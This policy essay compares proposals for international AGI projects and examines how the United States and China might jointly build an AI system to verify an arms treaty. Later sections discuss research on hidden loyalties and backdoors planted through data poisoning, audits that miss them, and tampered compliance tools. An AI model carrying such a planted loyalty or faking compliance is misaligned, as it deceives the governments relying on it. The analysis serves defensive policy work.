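In their proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), Hausenloy and colleagues point to CERN and ITER as projects that control a technology by concentrating it in one place. This comparison is weak, because neither project had to stop anyone else from building a similar machine. Most countries could not afford a large collider, and China, an ITER member, is building its own fusion reactor. MAGIC would have to stop companies that already know how to build advanced AI, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

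### Intelsat and the 52 percent vote

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, prefers the precedent of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat sold a service and paid its members a return on their investment. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that AGI, unlike a particle accelerator, would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses.

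The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat, a satellite communications network, in 1964. The Americans could have built the network alone, but they wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

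Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first. New members could reduce its share, but never below 50.5 percent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain questions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

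The United States had accepted that these terms were temporary. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to move management away from COMSAT. This is encouraging for allies who fear a permanent American majority, but less so for rivals, because the Soviet Union was not a member and started its own, much smaller network in 1971.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI and includes a draft treaty. Its author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chipmaking. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Members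 would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing the weights or choosing the values the system should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

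The two-thirds rule may constrain the United States less than it seems to. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or about 67.5 percent, just enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The main check would then be the other founders' consent, which the proposal requires but the draft treaty's voting clause omits.

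The proposal also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If the project had only two members, both would have to agree.

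### Allies first, or anyone with money

Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that would start with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, the partners would increase their investment and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last of five phases. He combines this with an international inspectorate and a treaty on chips, under which countries could import advanced chips only if the inspectorate had certified their rules for AI. He writes that the work could take decades but thinks it can proceed in small steps.

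The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, also published a design that combines an inspectorate with a joint project. One facility would carry out all the largest training runs, and the inspectorate would supervise how the facility shared the resulting models. Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, worked on policy at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he likewise wants to merge the leading AI efforts into one secure project, but says nobody has worked out a detailed plan.

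The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested "open global investment" as an alternative to a new intergovernmental laboratory. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world. Chinese investors could then share in the profits of an American company. But owning shares would not let China inspect the training data or stop the American government from interfering, so it would do little to make the system neutral.

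| Proposal | What it would build | Who joins at the start | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research, no advanced models of its own | No fixed list | Open |
| *Building CERN for AI* | Trustworthy AI, with its own computers | European countries and Canada | Not among the proposed members |
| EU programme | Data centres and research networks | EU countries, some partners uncertain | None planned |
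| MAGIC | All advanced AI, under a global ban on other projects | An initial coalition, open to all countries | Possible founder, with the United States |
| Intelsat for AGI | AGI, through hired companies | The United States and eight allies | May join later, but not as a founder |
| Allied partnership | The most advanced models | The United States and its allies | Agreements in the last phase |
| Open global investment | AGI, in regulated companies | Investors from any country | Its investors could buy shares |

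Four of the seven proposals would start with friendly countries only, and two of those four foresee some later arrangement with China. Only MAGIC suggests that the United States and China might launch the project together, as leaders of a larger group. None is a plan for two rivals to share control equally, so a US-China system would need rules that these proposals do not supply.

### Whether to let China in

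MAGIC needs China because its ban would fail if a country with enough chips and engineers stayed outside. MAGIC also predicts that states will accept the ban more readily if they share in the benefits, starting with discoveries in science and medicine. Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict, a disadvantage compared with a global project under the United Nations. Its plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly so that China might join later.

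Forethought's terms would still be hard for China to accept. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would hold 23 percent, less than the third it would need to block major decisions such as changing the system's values or releasing its weights. Countries that refused to follow the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Beijing could reasonably see the offer as an American monopoly with a minority stake for China. The history of the space station suggests that China might build its own system instead, as it did with its Tiangong station.

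The argument for excluding China is mainly about security. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour open membership, concede that it may conflict with keeping dangerous research secret, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive work. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and prefers that democracies govern such a powerful technology. These reasons are serious if the aim is to control AGI, but they don't justify excluding China from building a system meant to give both countries advice they can trust, because China could not trust it without a real part in making it.

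### The case against a joint project

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should first agree on red lines, or things no AI developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to enforce them. The essay assumes that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than safety research. If so, a new laboratory would do little good. One that tried to compete with AI companies would probably stay two or three generations behind them. Merging the companies into one project might make AI safer, but the author thinks their leaders would never agree.

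The essay has a point about political support when it notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight of AI. It adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who once said the world would need a "CERN for AGI", now favours something like the IAEA. But an inspectorate would also have to look inside companies and data centres that governments consider sensitive. It could also only police AI that others build, so two rivals who wanted a mediator they both trusted would still have to find one elsewhere.

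A joint project could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Forethought concedes that its project would, by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. But a project far ahead of its competitors would have room to slow down or pause at critical moments. This benefit looks doubtful if China stays outside with a strong programme of its own, because members would then have a reason not to pause. A project to build a single neutral adviser would carry less of this risk because it would not need the world's most powerful model, although it would still train engineers and spread techniques.

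The comparison with big science can also mislead about cost and time. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs of 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, far more than the European plan's €30 to 35 billion. CERN can spend decades building a machine because no company is likely to sell a better one first, but an AI project that took ITER's twenty years would produce an obsolete system.

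### The dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to build it together. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Around the same time, the White House accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". In the main earlier agreement, reached in 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

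Xi visited Washington in September, and the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent said it might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

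The governments already differ over the dialogue's name. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a cooler statement from China's foreign ministry that it "respects the US side's wording". A ministry spokesman kept the term "artificial intelligence" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing it.

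InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, notes that the White House has not yet said when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether a government would have to report what it knew if an AI agent from its country broke into a hospital's computers in the other country.

It is not yet clear whether the November meeting took place or what came of it. The agreement was easier to reach than a joint project would be, since neither country has to hand over model weights or admit inspectors to its data centres. The same summit produced a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. That presumably excludes the advanced chips China would be most likely to ask for in a deal to build AI together.

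## Dividing the building of an AI system between two rivals

The ISS partners could each build a module at home because they had to agree only on where the modules joined. An AI system has fewer places where separately built parts can meet. To find them, suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that limits how many mobile missile launchers each may keep and requires each to declare the number at every base. They then build an AI system together that compares the declarations with satellite images and with readings from radiation detectors at the gates. The system reports any mismatch to both governments at the same moment, for example if China declares 40 launchers at a base and the images show 43.

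Inspectors have done part of this job with a much simpler instrument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Experts from either side can check a neutron count against a known standard, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable test for an AI system.

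### From the specification to the running system

The two governments would start with a written specification of what counts as a mismatch between a declaration and the facts. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the IAEA separates checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete. If a government declares 40 launchers at a base and all 40 are there, the declaration is correct. It is complete only if there isn't another launcher hidden elsewhere, such as in a forest 200 kilometres away, and a system that monitors only declared bases can't check that.

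Both sides would draft the specification and could read every line, but the bargaining would give away some information. If China insisted that vehicles under tarpaulins should not count, the Americans would wonder whether it was hiding launchers that way. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes disagreements over the values that AI rules should reflect and over the role of the United Nations. Counting launchers avoids most of the argument about values, but the two governments would still have to agree on who decides doubtful cases.

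Each state would have to supply much of the training data itself, because only China knows exactly how many launchers were at a Chinese base on a given day. The other side would learn what those launchers look like from above in all weathers, and the sharpness of the images would show how good the satellites are. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, limits this kind of leak by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it as a model in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

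American inspectors could visit a few bases and compare their own count with the Chinese labels, but they could not check every image this way. A partner might hide a few harmful examples among millions of honest ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable intelligence services, treats detecting such examples reliably as an unsolved research problem.

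Either country, or a third one, could provide the building and the electricity, but the best chips would probably be American. People who work in a data centre learn how it is guarded and where its equipment is weak. A partner can count the chips and measure the power they draw from outside the racks, but it can't see whether somebody altered a chip at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a change could bypass every other protection.

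Training code is easier to share. Either side could write it, both could read it, and each could test the other's claims about it by training a small model. If the code came from a leading company, though, sharing it would reveal valuable methods for getting more out of each chip.

During the main training run, when the system acquires most of its ability, engineers learn things that seldom appear in the code, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together and what to do when errors suddenly rise. The partners could check the run afterwards without watching all of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating parts of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. For example, the operators might save the weights every hour. An inspector could then pick an hour at random, rerun it from the saved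 weights with the same data, and check whether the result matches the next saved set.

After the main training run, analysts from both countries would rate the system's draft reports, and developers would use the ratings to adjust the weights. Both sides could read all the ratings, which would show each what the other finds suspicious but not how the system had changed. If American analysts tended to mark blurred shapes as launchers and Chinese analysts tended to mark them as lorries, the number of violations the system reported would depend on the balance between the two groups.

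Each side would also want secret test cases, because a partner who knew the tests could train the system to pass them. But a test that used a photograph of a disguised launcher would reveal to China that American intelligence had found it. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on testing and shared infrastructure than on verification methods and written protocols. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI that runs the secret tests and releases only the result. The governments would then have two jointly built systems to worry about, although the second would have a narrower task.

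Once the system is running, the partners need to know that it is the one they tested. A program can calculate a short code, known as a hash, from all the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the hash. Both sides would compare the hash of the tested model with that of the running one. This comparison works only if the computer reports its contents accurately. The partners would also have to repeat the tests after every update.

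### Why the weights do not come in modules

The station's method suits much of this work. China could build the detectors at its gates and the United States could write the software that lines up satellite images, as long as each delivered files in an agreed format. Neither would need to see how the other's system works inside. The data centre can also be divided, with one country supplying the cooling and the other the power equipment.

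The weights are different because data from both sides change the same numbers. Take a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. An American example pulls the weight towards 2, a Chinese example pulls it towards 4, and each training step moves it halfway to the target. If the American example comes first, the weight goes to 1 and then to 2.5. If the Chinese example comes first, the weight goes to 2 and stays there, because it is already at the American example's target. The same American example therefore moves the weight by 1 in the first case and not at all in the second.

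Nobody could separate the final 2.5 into an American part and a Chinese part. A real model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them over a huge number of steps, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary training has no way to track how particular data influenced particular weights. A partner therefore can't deliver its share of the weights as a finished part, or remove that share when it leaves.

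Shi and colleagues designed a partial exception, FlexOlmo. It is a common type of model in which a small router chooses which of several sub-networks, known as experts, handle each piece of text. Developers normally train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each owner of private data takes a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it. The owner then hands over the expert but keeps the data. Anyone running the combined model can later switch that expert off, which removes the influence of its data.

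The design worked in tests with models of up to 37 billion weights. Adding the separately trained experts improved on the public model by 41 percent on average across 31 sets of tasks. But somebody has to train the public model first. The treaty example has a worse problem, because China would train the expert on Chinese launchers by itself and out of sight, and that expert is the part of the system that is supposed to catch China breaking the treaty.

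Each country could instead make its own copy of the same part, as ITER's members do. Both would train the whole model from the same data and code, then compare the results. If every weight matched, they would know that neither side had departed from the agreed procedure during the run, though any fault in the shared data would be in both copies.

Exact matches are possible, at least on a small scale. *LoopTitan* (2026) trained a small language model on 16 parallel processes and got exactly the same weights from four steps, an interruption and four more steps as from eight steps without a break. A full training run is far longer, and chips from different makers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, creating tiny differences that can grow as training continues. Washington and Beijing would therefore probably need identical chips, which American export controls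 make difficult.

Duplication works better for some of the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues require every connection between two secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. One device could be American and the other Chinese, and each government would need to trust only its own.

In a central laboratory, staff from both states would do all the work in one place. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), describes a centralized project for the United States alone. A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of new models, and either the staff or the leadership could start an emergency pause. Two rivals could copy the pause fairly easily, but the board would be harder to copy because Congress gives it its authority in the American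 plan, and the rivals have no common legislature.

A single site would also simplify security in some ways. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each protected store of weights to be kept inside one building and people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. In a joint laboratory, each pair could include one person from each country. But the draft's measures are meant to keep out the intelligence services of the strongest states, and a joint laboratory would give staff from one of those states valid passes.

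The three methods suit different stages.

| Stage | Separate parts | Same part made by both | Central laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No, since both must accept every line | Only as competing drafts | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, in agreed formats | For a few bases, as a check on the labels | Yes, if the states will hand it over |
| Chips and data centre | Yes | Yes, at about twice the price | Yes, but some state has to host it |
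| Training code | Yes | Yes, with a comparison of results | Yes |
| Main training run | Only with separate experts | Yes, with identical chips | Yes |
| Later training for behaviour | No, since all ratings affect the same weights | Yes, by repeating it from the same ratings | Yes |
| Testing | Yes, with secret tests from each side | Yes | Weak, because the staff would test their own work |
| Running and updating | Partly, with sensors apart from the model | Yes, with two copies that must agree | Yes, with both approving updates |

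A workable project would probably combine all three, with each country supplying sensors and data, a central site training the system, and a second training run elsewhere to check the first.

### What each side could take home

A large model might have a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy them in about 27 minutes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights that its developers put online for anyone to download. At the same size per weight, copying it over the same connection would take about 11 minutes.

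Neither partner could take its part of the space station and leave, because the modules and main frame were not designed to come apart easily in orbit (NASA, 2024). A partner who leaves an AI project with a copy of the model, however, gives up very little. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to protect models while they run, notes that a competitor can use, adjust or sell a stolen model at almost no extra cost. The partner who stays cannot confirm that the other has deleted its copy. Both would still lose the shared updates and each other's data. Without new Chinese data, for example, a monitoring system would slowly become worse at recognising Chinese launchers.

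Engineers can make copying much slower. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests hardware that limits the speed of every connection out of a data centre. At a million bits a second, copying the same 2 terabytes would take about 185 days, long enough for somebody to notice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) instead discusses limiting the total amount of data that leaves the building. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, for example, a thief could steal no more than that.

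Such a limit on outgoing data would suit the treaty system, which receives images and sends out only short reports. A thousand reports a day, at 2 kilobytes each, total 2 megabytes. At that rate, sending out 2 terabytes would take about 2,700 years. The limit stops a spy from copying the data out over a network, but it doesn't stop a host government from sending soldiers to take the disks.

Another approach ensures that nobody ever holds all the weights. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) split a model into consecutive blocks and give them to different participants. At intervals, neighbouring participants alter their blocks in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first block multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, for a total of 30. The participants can change the 6 to 12 and the 5 to 2.5 without changing the total. But if a thief copied the first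 block before the change and the second after it, the stolen blocks would multiply by 15. In a real model, the changes use large tables of random numbers, so the thief can't simply guess the correction.

After 10,000 such changes, two small models with roughly half a billion and a billion weights still gave practically the same answers. A thief who collected mismatched blocks and tried to repair them by further training needed at least 60 percent of the computing required to train from scratch. This method is the best technical answer to the copying problem so far, and it would give the partners some of the mutual dependence that the space station's partners have.

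Long and colleagues did not design their method for two states. They assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small share of the computers. If each state held half of the model, it would already have matching blocks for that half and would need to replace only the other half. They tested the method in simulations on single machines. They also warn that it prevents anyone from inspecting the complete weights, which the two governments would presumably want to do before trusting the system.

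### Skills, chips and military use

The treaty system would be good at finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images, and the same ability would help a country destroy them. Countries put nuclear missiles on lorries so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be fired in return. If the joint project taught American engineers to find Chinese launchers reliably, it could make China less secure, and vice versa. Both governments might therefore limit the system to declared bases and fairly blurred images, although it would then miss launchers hidden elsewhere.

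The engineers would also take general skills home. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American military strategy that relies on AI to combine information from many kinds of sensors and help commanders decide faster. Engineers who had spent three years combining satellite images with detector readings would be well qualified to work on it, or on a Chinese equivalent.

How much this matters depends on what each side already knows. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published a way of building very deep neural networks that greatly advanced the field. The basic methods have already spread, so a joint project would mainly add experience with large training runs and military data, which researchers don't usually publish.

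Governments have sometimes shared a sensitive technology because they wanted a rival to use it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. AI training methods are harder to separate from military uses, because the same method can improve both a system that monitors a treaty and one that targets weapons.

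Chip export controls would cause trouble from the start. The United States could license American chips for a sealed data centre in a third country, where Chinese engineers could use them but not take them apart. This would protect the chips, but China would have to rely on hardware it couldn't inspect. If China could examine the chips closely enough to trust them, it might learn how to make better ones. Older chips would ease both problems, but they would make training slower and more expensive.

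### Treaties in decades, models in months

AI companies replace their leading models within months, while ITER's members are still building their reactor twenty years after signing the treaty. Fujimoto and Benz similarly contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which developed over decades, slowly enough for negotiators to catch up.

The security measures might be the slowest parts of a joint AI project. Thiergart and colleagues say that secure buildings and new chip features need years of planning, and they aim to have the strongest protection available by 2028 or 2029. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods for checking AI agreements to need years of research before they are usable. The companies could develop several generations of models before the joint data centre opened.

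CERN offers a partial remedy, since it put its newest collider in a tunnel dug for an older one. The United States and China could likewise keep the building, sensors, specification and test procedures for many years and replace only the model. Each new model would still need a training run, a round of ratings and tests, and the approval of both governments. If that took a year, the joint system would always be at least a year old.

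An old model can still count launchers, but the inspected state could use newer AI to design better decoys, and each government would have a more capable system of its own. If the joint system found nothing at a Chinese base and the American one found three hidden launchers, the US government would trust the American system. The joint system might be most useful when it found something, because the Americans could confront China with a report that both governments had received, without revealing what their own satellites could do.

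### A smaller system from public methods

The partners could avoid many of these difficulties by building a modest system with older, public methods. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one of many options, a language model with 16 billion weights whose developers released the weights, the mix of training data, the settings and the training code. Two governments could start from something like it and retrain it themselves, or build an even smaller network that only processes images. Neither would have to reveal its best methods, and a departing engineer would take home little that was not already public.

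Public code doesn't entirely remove the chip problem. Instella's developers trained it on advanced American chips from AMD, of a kind the US government has restricted. But a smaller network could be trained on older chips, and both countries could afford to repeat the whole training run as a check.

Copying would matter less for military competition, but it could still make the system unreliable for inspections. Sixteen billion weights fill about 32 gigabytes, which the same fast connection could copy in under half a minute. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* warns that people who hold a model's weights can more easily find inputs that fool it. China, for example, could test painted covers and odd parking patterns on its own copy until the count fell from 43 to 40, and the United States could do the same. To counter this, the partners would have to guard the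 final weights, even if they had made them with public methods, or send human inspectors often enough to catch such tricks.

The bigger drawback is that a small system can do less. It could count 43 vehicles where the declaration lists 40. But if China replied that the other three were cranes under repair, the system probably couldn't read the maintenance records, compare them with older images and judge whether the explanation was plausible. People would have to do that, with their usual suspicions. A system that advised both governments on sanctions, or proposed terms in a dispute, would need far broader knowledge and skill, so the partners would again have to consider large models, advanced chips and methods they would rather keep to themselves.

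## Whether both sides could treat the result as neutral

Suppose the United States and China jointly build a system for counting missile launchers, and it reports 43 at a Chinese base that declared 40. China will wonder whether the Americans planted a bias in it. When the system finds nothing wrong at the next base, the United States will wonder whether the Chinese planted one. Both governments know more about the system than they would if one had bought it from the other. But building it together tells them more about where it came from than about whether its answers are fair, and it doesn't settle who controls it.

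### What the builders can know

A partner in the project can examine the training data, the code and the records of the training run. An outsider has only the finished model, which is poor evidence of neutrality. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a finished model rarely exposed a narrow hidden loyalty, while checking its training data worked better. The study used small public models and tested them only from the outside. A government with full access to the weights might do better, but it could not be sure of finding everything.

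Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a leading commercial model that consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this, but Kwon and colleagues worry more about deliberately hidden loyalties, because public criticism and lost customers can't correct a fault nobody has seen.

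The training data is therefore the most useful thing for a partner to see, but also what each state would most like to keep to itself. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) points out that when participants train a shared model while keeping their data on their own premises, nobody can audit what shaped it. If China kept its launcher photographs inside its own buildings, the Americans could again judge only the finished model.

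A joint project also gives access to the people most likely to tamper with it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists foreign powers and company insiders among those who might plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and the other state's engineers in a joint laboratory would fit both descriptions. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar danger in tools for checking compliance. Rivals may trust such a tool more if they develop it together, but one of them could hide a weakness in it and later exploit it to fake compliance. The partners would need checks that still worked even if half the staff were trying to defeat them.

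### Repeating the training

One way for both governments to check the system is to repeat the training from the same data and code and compare the weights. They would first record a hash of every file, so that neither could change a file unnoticed.

Repeating the training run to check the result requires a second set of identical chips. Even a perfect match wouldn't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted in the data before the governments sealed it, so they would still have to search the data.

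If the two runs ended with different weights, the governments would have to find out whether somebody had cheated or just installed different software. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), details such as the version of a driver can alter the results, so outsiders can't currently recompute a model and use its hash to detect tampering. The governments could agree to accept small differences, but that might let a cheat make small changes undetected.

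Repeating only random stretches of the run would take less computation but give less certainty. Suppose the inspectors repeat 300 of 10,000 stretches. They would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false stretch if there were 100, and a 3 percent chance if there were only one.

It is unclear whether tampering with a single stretch of training could create a lasting loyalty. Later training can wear away a planted behaviour, and the defence in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* relies partly on this effect. No training follows the final stretches, so the inspectors should probably always repeat those.

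Someone would also have to read the code, because a program can appear to train a model while doing something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that checking training code for such tricks may be much easier than finding hidden faults in software generally. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to show that the record a developer presents is the only one that could have produced the weights. When they wrote, they estimated that such a check was one to six years away.

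*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a public record of the training that anyone could check easily, without trusting whoever ran it. An honest trainer could always produce a valid record, and the chance of a false one passing would depend on how much computing went into making it. In practice, the method relies on a small program that measures the rest of the system, and its designers have deliberately made that program hard to read, so each government would want to know who wrote it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues more broadly that certificates of this kind move trust from the model to whoever vouches for it.

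### Comparing two systems, or choosing at random

The two governments could each train a system and compare the answers, much as physicists at CERN compare results from two detectors. Nobody would need to find a hidden loyalty in advance, because the two systems would disagree as soon as the loyalty affected an answer. For example, the Chinese system might leave out three launchers that the American one counted.

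The two sides would pay for two complete projects, but each could keep its methods secret, which both might prefer. Comparing the systems' results would help least where both systems make the same mistakes. If each missed one launcher in ten, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. A good decoy could fool both, so the real figure would be higher.

Unlike the physicists, China would have a reason to rig its result, by training a system to find 40 launchers. Comparing the counts shows which three vehicles the governments disagree about, but not which count is right. The governments can then look at the photographs or send somebody to the base.

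Arms inspectors can choose one box at random to use and dismantle the others to check them. This achieves little with copies of a model, because the weights are identical and a loyalty to one partner would be in every copy. The partners would have to train several models separately, choose one at random to use, and examine the rest. Even then, planted data could affect all of them, and an engineer can't open a model and see its purpose the way an inspector might find a radio transmitter in a box.

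Random selection works better for the computers, but it is still less effective than in a warhead inspection. Suppose the partners buy 100 servers, dismantle 20 at random and use the other 80. If a single rigged server is enough to do harm, there is a four in five chance that it will be among those they use. Inspectors use only one of their boxes to measure a warhead, so a rigged box matters only if they happen to choose it.

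### A treaty that a machine has to read

The partners in the space station could leave "peaceful purposes" undefined because each decided which uses of its own modules were peaceful, as their side letters confirmed. Rival states that share a single AI could not each apply their own definition in this way. Suppose an arms treaty limits "deployed" missile launchers without saying whether one in a repair shop counts. The Americans might count it and the Chinese might not, and the treaty could still survive for years. But a shared AI that has to decide whether China broke the limit must choose one meaning.

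The system could copy the space station by applying the Chinese reading at Chinese bases and the American reading at American ones. But each state would then be judged by its own rules, so the system would hardly be a check on either. It would be better to report both that the base has 43 launchers and that three of them are under repair. That works if the governments want only a description, but not if they want a verdict.

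*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests using the treaty itself as the shared target. States would design their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to obey instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for clauses that its task might violate and consider the plausible readings of each, and it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if that risk was above a level the parties had accepted. The proposal concerns each state's own agents, but two states could use the same method for a shared system.

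AI models are already fairly good at legal argument. In the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary case in international law, judges gave average to superior marks to anonymous written arguments produced by an AI, although they thought the arguments were better organised than reasoned.

However, a model's explanations may not match what it did. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify an unwritten rule of international law without following that method themselves. The models should have looked for evidence of what states do and believe the law requires, but they relied partly on sources such as reports from non-profit organisations. A government that lost a ruling could therefore not rely on the system's written reasons to check whether the ruling was fair, even if it had helped to build the system.

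The main objection is that states can agree on a treaty's text and still disagree about what it means. A neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that helps the government. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that states are unlikely to want agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible. If each state had its own agents, the two sets might follow slightly different versions of the same treaty. With one shared system, the governments would argue over the treaty's meaning before training, because only one of them could get its reading.

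Language differences make neutrality harder to achieve. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses a verb closer to "recognises". Diplomats have tolerated the difference for more than four decades, but an AI system that had to apply both texts would need a rule for which one prevails.

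The negotiators could try to settle more questions in advance. An AI can read a very long treaty, so they could write separate rules for individual bases and list hundreds of doubtful cases. But they would need longer to agree on such a text, and it might contain contradictions.

They could also set up a tribunal and train the system to follow its rulings. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the judges could decide imaginary cases before real ones arose. For example, they could rule on the launcher in the repair shop before anyone had accused China of a violation. But the governments would argue about the judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Either government could block appointments to a tribunal under an AI treaty in the same way.

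A government could also try to influence the system after signing. Under the usual rules for reading treaties, an interpreter considers how the parties have applied the treaty since they made it. A state might publish masses of misleading material about how the treaty had been applied, in the hope that AI models would absorb it. The Pravda network is a precedent of sorts. This group of websites and social media accounts published up to 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. The partners could limit the damage by letting the system consult only records both had approved, but then each could keep out evidence it disliked.

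Building the system jointly would let the two governments test it on cases until both accepted its answers, without having to agree on how it reached them. They would probably discover early on that they disagreed about many of the cases. Discovering this during a test is better than discovering it during a crisis, but they would still have to resolve the disagreements, and no set of tests would cover every case.

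### When one side refuses

Joint control is the easiest part to write down. The partners could require a digital key from each government to run a new version of the model or change its rules.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes hardware that could enforce such an arrangement. A secure processor would monitor the data and instructions going to and from an AI chip and block any computation that broke the agreed rules. If somebody tampered with the chip, it would disable itself. The parties, or an agreed number of them, could change the rules by approving an update, though in a two-member project both members would have to approve it.

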